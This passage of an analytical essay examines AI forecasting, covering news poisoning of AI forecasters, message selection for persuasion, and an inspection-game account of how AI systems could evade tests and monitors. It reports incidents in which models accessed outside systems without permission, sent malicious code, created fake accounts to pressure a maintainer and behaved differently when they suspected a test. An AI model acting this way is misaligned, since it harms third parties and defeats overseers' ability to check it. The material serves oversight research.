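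In a second experiment, 1,171 people played an election game for money. Players could pay $1 to vote, which raised their team's chance of winning, and then gained or lost $2 depending on the result. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the stated chance of winning was 20 points away from even, and by 6.9 points when it was 40 points away. Stated vote shares had no detectable effect on voting.

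Effects of that size could matter in a close race such as Michigan in 2016, which Hillary Clinton lost by 0.2 points after forecasters had put her chance of winning the presidency at 70 to 99 percent. But researchers disagree about whether the effect occurs in real elections. *So What About That Claim That Probabilistic Election Forecasts Depress Voter Turnout* (Gelman, 2020) reviews the dispute. Oleg Urminsky had pooled four of his own studies, with 854 people, and found no significant effect on intentions to vote (p = 0.13). A co-author of *Projecting Confidence* replied that 93 percent of people in that paper's survey said they would vote, which leaves little room for an effect to show. Gelman thought Urminsky's result was too noisy to settle the question, and concluded that he did not know whether forecasts could swing an election.

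The best evidence from real voting comes from exit polls. Westwood and colleagues cite a study which found that turnout in French overseas territories was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls were released. Exit polls leave little doubt about the result, so an ordinary forecast should have a smaller effect. If it is mainly the leader's supporters who stay at home, a confident election forecast also makes the predicted result less likely, unlike a forecast of a bank failure, which can help cause the failure.

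Market prices can react to a forecast within minutes. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's live model misinterpreted partial counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60 percent chance of winning the House. Their price on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50 percent, and yields on US government bonds jumped by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Traders could see the same partial counts, so the forecast may not explain the whole movement.

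### Tampering with a trusted forecaster

Someone who wants a particular outcome could use a forecast to cause it, even if training hasn't given the system a bad incentive. In the bank example, the system's owner could bet against the bank, publish a forecast of 0.95 and profit from the run. The forecast would come true, and the system's record would improve.

Where forecasts have less influence, biasing a few of them reduces the owner's overall accuracy very little. Adding 20 points to one forecast in every hundred raises the average Brier score by about 0.0004 if the originals were accurate. That is less than the gap between superforecasters and the best AI on ForecastBench, and even that gap is too small to distinguish from luck. There are no public measurements of how often owners bias forecasts this way.

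Outsiders who can't change a forecasting model can still change what it reads. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) had a model write one false news report for each question, favouring a direction chosen in advance. The imagined attacker knows only the question and has no access to the forecasting system. They added the reports to archives of genuine news and let three systems search them: a simple one that searches once, and reconstructions of the AIA Forecaster and of xAI's Grok system. In the table, "found" is the share of runs whose search returned the false report, and "switched" is the share of opposing forecasts that moved to the report's side.

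| Questions | Single search: found / switched | AIA Forecaster: found / switched | Grok system: found / switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 17% / 33% | 88% / 33% | 90% / 41% |
| Sports | 23% / 16% | 88% / 22% | 85% / 26% |
| Politics | 33% / 31% | 98% / 63% | 97% / 74% |
| Economic data | 28% / 30% | 89% / 46% | 83% / 57% |

The thorough search that makes the best systems accurate also leads them to the false report. Some of the changes in forecasts are probably due to chance, since the simple system changed more of its share-price forecasts than its searches can explain. But the false content clearly matters, because a genuine article in the same position changed forecasts only a third as often. Asking a model to spot the fakes did not help much, because it also labelled nearly half of the genuine articles as fabricated.

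Average accuracy hardly changed, because the attacker's chosen direction was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A developer who monitored only accuracy would miss the attack.

The archives held only a few thousand passages each, which made the false reports easier to find than they would be on the open web. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) used 17.4 million articles, and searches still found 84 percent of the planted ones. One planted article moved 56 percent of the forecasts it opposed across the 50 percent line, and ten moved 89 percent. Rerunning the system alone moved about 12 percent. Labelling the articles as coming from a major news agency or an obscure site made no difference. However, the forecasts came from small models that did worse than a constant forecast of the base rate even without an attack.

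One of their cases closely resembles the bank example. It involved forecasting whether Tether, which issues a digital currency pegged to the dollar, would become insolvent in 2025. Five false articles about missing reserves and regulators' findings raised the forecast probability of insolvency from 0.15 to 0.95. If enough holders trusted such a forecast, planted news could start a run even though the forecaster had no incentive to cause one.

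To defend against planted articles, Zhang and Stadie combined a filter for suspicious passages with a method that splits the archive into parts, forecasts from each separately and takes the median. The combination withstood four planted articles but not sixteen. It also discarded 39 percent of the genuine news and changed 29 percent of decisions when there was no attack. A system that searches the open web can't split the archive, so it can use only the filter. Neither study documents a real attack on a forecasting system, though Zhang and Stadie note that fabricated press releases have moved prices before.

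Traders have a motive to tamper with the event. Someone who holds a million "yes" shares, each paying $1 if the event happens, gains $100,000 on average from anything that raises its probability by ten points. Alexander mentions people who threatened journalists to suppress information that would have made them lose their bets. He thinks such cases are rare and worries more about traders who exploit resolution rules that differ from the ordinary meaning of a question, though he gives no figures for either. It might be cheaper to manipulate AI forecasts by pushing the price in a thinly traded market, since many AI forecasters start from the market price and stay close to it.

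### Forecasts as the opinions of AI

Alexander thinks forecasting could become the "opinion layer" of AI. Chatbots now mostly decline to give opinions on controversial subjects or repeat the user's own. He doesn't want them to adopt the views of their makers or of governments. Forecasts offer a middle ground, because developers can choose a method by how well it predicts events. An AI asked how to vote would describe what the country might look like under each candidate and leave the user to decide which is better. If asked about a marriage, it might put the chance of divorce within five years at 85 percent.

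He accepts that a company or government could bias such systems, or that the training data could do so by accident. He proposes that AIs bet against each other in prediction markets, and that people trust the AI that wins the others' money or use the market price.

This would work fairly well for questions that resolve soon and have active markets. An owner who made a system too optimistic about next quarter's inflation would lose money to rivals. Planted news would be less effective if some traders knew it was false, though not if they all relied on systems that had read the same false report.

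It works much less well for the questions people most want opinions on. Choosing between candidates requires causal forecasts, and Alexander says that no resolution rule can make a conditional market measure causal effects. Many effects of a policy also take decades to appear. Two AI forecasters put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI at 1 and 2.2 percent. Alexander, whose movement is working for such a treaty, decided the question was probably outside their competence. He may be right, but he could not have used a market to check this in time for the answer to be useful.

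Trading profits would not prove that a company's chatbot is honest either, because the company could trade on one forecast and show users another. In the bank example, anyone who bet on the biased system's forecast would profit.

Alexander also expects people to accept a precise probability more readily from a machine than from a human expert. That would make good forecasts more useful, but also more likely to change the outcomes they predict. A couple who read that they have an 85 percent chance of divorce may decide not to marry, and then nobody can check the forecast.

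## Predicting how people will respond in order to persuade them

A campaign that wants a particular reaction can have a language model write many messages and predict how the audience would respond to each, then send the one with the best predicted response. The benefit depends on how well the model predicts people's responses and on how much the messages differ.

### Choosing the best of many messages

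Suppose a campaign has n messages, and each would shift the audience's average opinion by a different amount. These true effects have a standard deviation σ, and their correlation with the model's predictions is ρ. If both are normally distributed, a message whose prediction is z standard deviations above average has a true effect that is, on average, ρσz above average. The highest of n predictions is on average m(n) standard deviations above the mean, so sending that message instead of a random one gains

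ρ × σ × m(n).

For 100 messages, m is about 2.5. With a correlation of 0.4 and a spread of 2 percentage points, the gain is 0.4 × 2 × 2.5, or 2 points.

| Correlation | Spread of true effects | Messages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 points | 10 | 1.2 points |
| 0.4 | 2 points | 100 | 2.0 points |
| 0.4 | 2 points | 10,000 | 3.1 points |
| 0.8 | 2 points | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 0.1 | 2 points | 100 | 0.5 points |
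| 0.4 | 0.5 points | 100 | 0.5 points |

Doubling the correlation between predicted and actual persuasiveness doubles the gain, while writing a hundred times as many messages raises it by only about half. If the messages hardly differ in persuasiveness, even perfect predictions add little. If the correlation is zero, using the predictions is no better than picking a message at random.

A campaign could also test its messages on people. Suppose people's opinions after reading a message have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale. If about 30 people read each message, their average opinions would also have a correlation of 0.4 with the true effects. A model with that accuracy therefore replaces a pilot study that tests 100 messages on 3,000 people. The model would need a correlation of 0.8 to replace a pilot with 28,000 people.

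In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of selection in live conversations. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive, but leading commercial models only about 0.6 points. The commercial models' replies may be more alike, leaving the reward model less to choose from.

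### Predicting the average response

Language models predict people's average responses fairly well. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how representative samples would answer under each condition, and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. The predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. Accuracy stayed high for studies that were not public before GPT-4's training cutoff, so leakage of the results into its training data does not explain the accuracy.

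*Nature* has since published a revised version. In a commentary on it, the economist Bickley notes that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. This overestimate doesn't affect which message a campaign would choose, because halving every prediction leaves the ranking unchanged, but it would mislead a campaign about whether any message is worth sending. He also says that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccine messages may still rank existing ones by how much harm they would do.

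A correlation of 0.85 would imply a gain of over 4 points in the example above, but a campaign should expect less. The 70 experiments covered many subjects, and telling a strong experiment from a weak one is easier than ranking a hundred messages on one subject. If predictions within one subject varied a quarter as much as they do across all the experiments, and the errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to about 0.37. The published version also covers 15 megastudies, which test many interventions against each other, and the correlations were lower in those.

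*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 percent accuracy on the outcomes of 276 economics experiments, with lower accuracy on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. *The AI interviewer* reports that a replication of 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions. An interaction occurs when a treatment's effect depends on the conditions or the person, and anyone tailoring a message needs to know about these differences.

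Simulated groups can also respond in the same direction as human groups. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play members of small groups making foreign-policy decisions in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*. In five of six comparisons, the treatment effect had the same direction as in the human groups. Random guessing would do at least that well 11 percent of the time. The human results had also been public since 2022, so GPT-4o's training data may have included information about them.

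### Predicting one person

A model can predict a group accurately with almost no information about its members. If each of 10,000 voters independently has a 60 percent chance of supporting a policy, a model given only that probability can predict the share who support it to within about one point. Its best guess about any single voter will be wrong 40 percent of the time.

The most ambitious attempt to predict individual choices is *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), which fine-tuned an open language model on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The model reads a description of the experiment and the person's choices so far, then predicts the next one. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that the model's average logarithmic error was 0.51 on a well-known game with two options at each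 step. This means the model typically gave the option the person chose a probability of about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Critics dispute that Centaur is a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of cognition. The missing mechanism matters to a persuader only if it makes the predictions fail, which it can do in new situations, such as when people read a newly written message. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) tested related methods, which predict behaviour from a language model's reading of the task. Under new experimental conditions, some predictions got the direction of a relationship backwards.

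"Digital twins" are models that imitate a particular person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built them by giving a language model each person's answers to over 500 questions. They ran 19 new studies on 1,784 of these people and asked the twins the same questions. They measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the answer scale.

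| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (the model's own guess) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly higher than the 0.734 the model gets without any information about the person. The correlation is more informative because it shows whether the twins' predictions track differences between people, and it is low.

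An earlier study reported much better results. According to *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and used the interviews to build agents, which reproduced those people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Peng and colleagues point out that the earlier study's correlations compared different questions for the same person, whereas their own compared different people on the same question. A model can do well on the earlier study's measure just by predicting that each person holds the popular opinions.

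*Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a persuader needs. It uses ratings that 301 young smokers gave to messages about quitting in an earlier study. The "digital twins", which were language models given seven of a person's ratings, predicted that person's other ratings exactly 45 to 49 percent of the time on a five-point scale, compared with at most 39 percent for models without those ratings. Some of this improvement may come from learning that a person rates everything highly, which doesn't help to choose between two messages for that person. The ratings also measure how helpful a message seemed, not whether anyone smoked less.

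### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest persuasion experiments suggest that predicting how individuals will respond has contributed little to persuasion so far. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* measured how much conversations with language models change political opinions and what makes a model more persuasive. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. A conversation of about nine minutes moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation.

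| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Tailoring to the individual | 0.4 points |
| Reward model, leading commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| Prompt that asks for facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Reward model, open models | 2.3 points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 points |

Personal tailoring never added more than one point, whether the researchers put the person's views in the prompt or trained models on personal data. Evidence from other studies is less consistent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than generic ones.

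The number of factual claims a model makes explains much more of its persuasiveness. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the changes that made models more persuasive worked mostly by increasing the number of claims. Those changes also made the claims less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, with 30 percent of its claims inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

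*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) supports this explanation. The researchers matched AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. But it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had since had extra coaching. People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the other side had made things up.

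In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. This experiment barely tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which concerns persuading people to act against their own interests. Among people whom the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

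### Opinions and actions

A campaign usually wants people to vote, donate or sign something, and the messages that change minds may not be the ones that get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people in Britain to sign real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Across the eight strategies they compared, effects on opinions did not correlate significantly with effects on signing.

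The strategies raised signing by 16.2 to 23.7 points, so knowing the best one in advance would have gained about 4 points over picking at random. A campaign that chose the strategy with the largest effect on opinions would have given people lots of information about the issue, which was the worst strategy for getting signatures.

Simulated people could lead a campaign to overestimate how much people act on their beliefs. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three small models to simulate 59,508 participants in a climate experiment across 62 countries. The correlation between belief in climate change and taking action was only 0.11 among the real participants but 0.39 among the simulated ones, and one prompt raised it to 0.75.

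### Persuasion outside a survey

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot for everyday use. With some of them, the chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, these voters' opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation on the subject moved another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much.

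The chatbot often had no chance to bring up basic income. Only 60 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade saw it mention the subject, even after the researchers added prompts about the economy to the home page. But lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect. If the other 40 percent were unaffected, the average effect on those who saw a mention was still only about 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark has little room for the many claims that make chatbots persuasive.

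The hidden persuasion amounts to a shift of about 1 point in a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, with a 95 percent interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The results don't rule out a shift of that size, which could decide a close vote if a company reached most voters. Basic income was also a favourable subject for hidden persuasion because it fits into conversations about jobs and money. People raise subjects such as immigration with chatbots less often.

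### Does skill at forecasting events carry over?

None of these studies tested the same models on both public events and individuals, so they don't show whether a model that predicts one well also predicts the other well. There are reasons to expect only a weak link. A forecaster can search for news about an election or a central bank, and search improved every model's score on FABench. But it can't find news about how one voter will react to a leaflet, and 500 survey answers raised the twins' accuracy by only 0.014.

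A model that predicts people's answers well doesn't reliably predict how a message will change them. In the climate experiment, the simulated answers were nearly as close to individuals' real answers as those of simple statistical models, but the errors in the predicted treatment effects were about twice as large. Across countries, the correlation between errors on individual answers and errors on treatment effects was only 0.10. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that best matched individual answers, the predicted effects got worse in eight of nine cases. A persuader who picks a model because it simulates individual voters realistically could therefore get worse predictions of which message works.

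However, many of these results come from models much weaker than the ones that now match superforecasters. The smokers study suggests that people's past reactions to similar messages are more useful than general facts about those people. Companies that run chatbots or social networks have far more data on such reactions than any academic study, and they could test whether it helps without publishing the results.

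## Inspecting a system that can predict the inspection

Predicting people can also be useful when those people are inspectors. A factory that can guess when inspectors will come can pass inspection by obeying the rules only on those days. Developers and governments inspect AI systems by testing them before release and reading records of what they do afterwards. Both checks get weaker if the system can tell when they will happen.

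### The inspection game

Suppose a violation gains g if nobody inspects and costs d if somebody does. If the chance of inspection is q, a violation brings on average

(1 − q)g − qd.

A violation gains g if it is not inspected and loses d if it is. If inspections happen at random with probability q, the expected gain from a violation is (1 − q)g − qd, which is zero or less when q is at least g/(g + d). With g = 1 and d = 4, that threshold is 20 percent. An inspector who checks a random 25 percent of occasions therefore deters violations, since each one would lose 0.25 on average.

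Now suppose the inspected party can sort occasions into two equal halves, one with a 45 percent chance of inspection and the other with a 5 percent chance. The average is still 25 percent. A violation in the first half loses 1.25 on average, but one in the second half gains 0.75. The party therefore obeys the rules in the first half and breaks them in the second, where the inspector catches one violation in 20. To deter violations, the chance of inspection has to reach the threshold in each group of occasions that the party can tell apart, not just on average.

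The inspector would record violations in only 10 percent of inspections, although the true rate is 50 percent, because nine tenths of the inspections fall in the first half, where there are no violations.

This takes little forecasting skill. Someone who always puts the chance of inspection at 25 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, while someone who can tell the two halves apart scores 0.1475. The difference of 0.04 is about the gap between the public and the best AI on ForecastBench, though that benchmark has no questions about inspections, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale. Deterrence can fail with a much smaller advantage. If the chances in the two halves are 25 + x and 25 − x percent, it fails once x exceeds 5, which corresponds to an improvement in the Brier score of only 0.0025.

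### Air pollution on unmonitored days

Some of the best evidence that people exploit predictable inspections comes from air pollution in the United States. Under the federal Clean Air Act, many monitors take a reading once every six days, on a schedule fixed in advance. If officials instead picked one day in six at random, a penalty of five times the gain would be enough to deter violations in the simple game. Because the schedule is known, no penalty can deter them on the other five days, when the chance of inspection is zero.

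Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data, which do not depend on the monitors' schedule, and found that air quality was significantly worse on days when the monitors were off. The gap arose because pollution fell briefly on monitored days, and it fell most in high-pollution periods, when a city was most at risk of failing the standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, so local governments may have helped coordinate the cuts. The counties with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of wood-product manufacturing and mining, according to a summary by the American Economic Association.

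The game fits this case only loosely, because a monitor measures the air of a whole area and no single factory faces the penalty alone. But the pattern matches the game's prediction, including the misleading record, since the official readings came from unusually clean days.

A second case involves actual forecasts. Local governments predict pollution to issue public alerts, and some also run the monitors used to judge their compliance. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors stopped sampling on alert days. People suspected officials of switching off one monitor in Jersey City during a 2013 traffic jam, and that monitor sampled 33 percent less on alert days. The same method, applied to more than 1,300 monitors across the country, found clusters of monitors that behaved similarly in 14 metropolitan areas. This doesn't prove intent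 in any one place, because equipment might also fail more often on hot, smoggy days.

### How to restore deterrence, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to choose inspections at random, which prevents the system from predicting them, just as random play prevents prediction in matching pennies. The inspector then has less freedom to concentrate on suspicious cases, but can still check risky occasions more often if the chance of inspection on all the others stays above the threshold. Random selection fails if the system can see which occasions are inspections, for example because a test looks different from ordinary work.

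Inspecting more often also works. In the example, raising the chance of inspection in the second half from 5 to 20 percent increases the average from 25 to 32.5 percent, which requires 30 percent more inspections. But this assumes that the inspector knows how the other side sorts occasions.

With a larger penalty, rare inspections can deter violations. If the penalty is 19 times the gain instead of four, a 5 percent chance of inspection is enough. But a larger penalty also does more harm to honest parties when inspectors make mistakes. If one inspection in 100 wrongly finds a violation, a party that never breaks the rules and is inspected a quarter of the time loses, on average, 0.0475 times the gain per occasion under the larger penalty, compared with 0.01 times under the smaller one.

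The inspector can also reduce the gain from a violation. With the original penalty, a 5 percent chance deters any violation worth less than about 0.21. For an AI system, this means giving it fewer permissions and less access to the outside world, which also makes it less useful for honest work.

The last remedy is to keep records and review them later. If a review catches a share r of the violations that inspectors missed, the total chance of being caught is q + (1 − q)r. In the second half of the example, a review that catches 16 percent of the missed violations restores the 20 percent threshold. The inspected party would have to predict which records people will read months later, and with what tools. But by then the harm has happened, and somebody has to store and search the records.

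AI companies have had to search very large numbers of transcripts for misbehaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents. Anthropic did not find the fourth, from January, until August, when it was gathering transcripts for the independent evaluation group METR. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of these, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found no further cases of similar severity.

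OpenAI's reviews have been slow as well. In September, the company disclosed six safety incidents, the earliest from the previous October (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It now aims to publish the simplest cases within six business days. A review that arrives 11 months after an incident can do little about the model that misbehaved, though it can still improve the next one.

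### Does a penalty mean anything to an AI system?

A fine costs a factory money. If inspectors catch an AI system breaking a rule, its developer can block the action, retrain the model, remove its permissions or shut it down. Whether any of this sets the system back depends on what it is trying to achieve, if anything, and nobody knows how to put a number on d, the loss from being caught.

The threshold from the game also matters in training, even if penalties mean nothing to the model. Suppose that in reinforcement learning, obeying a rule scores 0, an undetected violation scores 1 and a detected one scores −4. Training then reinforces violations in situations where the scoring process detects fewer than 20 percent of them, because their average score there is positive. A model that can recognize those situations can learn to break the rule only there, without planning anything.

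Inspection loses most of its deterrent effect once training ends, because a model that is caught does not learn from it unless developers include the record in later training. Inspection still protects people by stopping harmful actions or leading to fixes, but this protection is proportional to the share of harmful actions checked, with no threshold at 20 percent. Checking a random 25 percent of actions stops a quarter of the harmful ones. If all the harmful actions occur where the chance of a check is 5 percent, inspection stops one in 20.

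Some models write about the consequences of training. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that sometimes considered, during reinforcement learning, how its actions might shape future models. It sometimes avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and sometimes asked for a negative reward for its own attempt. The assumption that the inspected party wants to escape the penalty, as a factory owner would, therefore doesn't always fit.

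### Recognising a test

Researchers have measured evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, many times. A model can recognise a test from clues in the material in front of it, such as an implausible company name. Predicting what overseers will do in next month's audit is a different ability, because it depends on decisions that people have not yet made.

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A model that can predict inspections mostly threatens the audit, because an audit consists of tests and the model may behave differently when tested.

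By 2025, models could already sometimes tell that they were being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) and often worked out their exact purpose.

In 2026, some researchers looked for awareness by reading the model's written reasoning or asking it afterwards what the task was for, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues did for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, which can reveal a suspicion the model never writes down. The figure for Mythos 5.2 comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's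 latest tests.

| Model | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Suspected a test without writing it down | 29% of transcripts |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Wrote that the task might be an alignment test | 2% of runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Called it an alignment test when asked afterwards | 45% of answers |
| GPT-6 Astra | Wrote that the results from its tools were fabricated | 89% of runs |
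| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Considered whether it was in an evaluation | 96% of runs of one test |

The rows use different tests and definitions, so they do not form a trend. The two Mythos 5 figures show how much the results depend on the method. The model rarely raised the possibility unprompted, but it could often identify the purpose when asked.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Given one prompt from a test and one from ordinary use, the probe distinguished them more than 70 percent of the time in every model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So the models carry some information about the difference, but a probe cannot show that they act on it.

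Test awareness also seems highest where tests matter most. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview's test awareness rose in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found test awareness in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

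The inspection game illustrates what these rates could mean. Suppose a quarter of all occasions are tests, and a model mistakes 1 percent of real work for a test. If it recognises 29 percent of tests, then about 19 percent of the occasions it takes for real work are tests, just below the threshold in the example. If it recognises 96 percent, that figure falls to about 1 percent. The penalty and the share of tests are invented, so these are not estimates for any real system. But they show that if a model recognises even a few tests, the inspector can stay above the threshold only by testing more often than would otherwise be necessary.

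### What models do when they suspect a test

The most detailed evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when UK AISI was testing Mythos 5's hacking skills with internet access on and safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

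Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60 percent of runs. The later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent, and Opus 5.5 never did in 300 runs. The newer Claude models also said much more often that they were in an alignment test. AISI could not tell whether they were better aligned or only better at spotting the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

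In the original incident, the model made the opposite mistake and treated real people as part of the exercise. When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that he must be simulated because his project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers have such files. Awareness can therefore change behaviour in either direction, since models that suspected an alignment test generally held back, while a model that believed its targets were simulated had a reason to carry on.

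In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas polluters did better on monitored days. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct objective and telling it an incorrect one each changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

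One recent result resembles the air-pollution case. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment measures how agents behave. With the line, cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent for Fable 5.2 but only from 57 to 53 percent for Fable 5.1. The findings come from a couple of days' work, and the post calls them very tentative. The line might also have reduced cheating by reminding the model that its conduct mattered, even if the model never considered getting caught.

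### Predicting the overseers

No forecasting tournament tests whether models can predict their overseers, so a good score does not show that a model could guess which transcripts a safety team will read. Even a model that is good at predicting audits might have no tendency to use the predictions, and its Brier score would not show whether it does.

Forecasting skill may carry over only weakly to predicting inspections. The best systems owe much of their accuracy to web search, which can't find a private audit plan. Models also predict individuals much less well than large groups, and a safety team may be only a few people. But some inspections are so regular that predicting them takes no skill, as with the air monitors, whose calendar anyone could read. If an overseer audits every release in the same way, or reviews the same kind of record each week, a mediocre forecaster can predict the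 inspection as well as a superhuman one can.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. If monitors miss more of the misbehaviour in what they inspect, a model is less likely to be caught even when the number of inspections stays the same.

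### Forecasting the system

Overseers can forecast the system too, and they have large advantages because they can run experiments on it that it cannot run on them. They can start the same model from the same point hundreds of times, change one detail, and count how often each result occurs.

In its investigation, AISI took a summary of the task from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. AISI then had the model continue from each version 25 times with simulated tools. The model continued the attack every time, even with all 16 clarifications. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs (12 percent), though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

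Asking the model would have given a much worse forecast. Given enough clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, then carried it out when the task resumed. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same discrepancy in most of the other models they tested. A model's written reasoning can also mislead overseers. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's conclusion that one of its monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident because the model's bad arguments made its actions look justified.

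A few hundred test runs cannot rule out rare behaviour. Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, but a true rate of 1 percent would be compatible with that result even if the runs were independent. At that rate, the model would make about 10,000 attempts over a million similar tasks.

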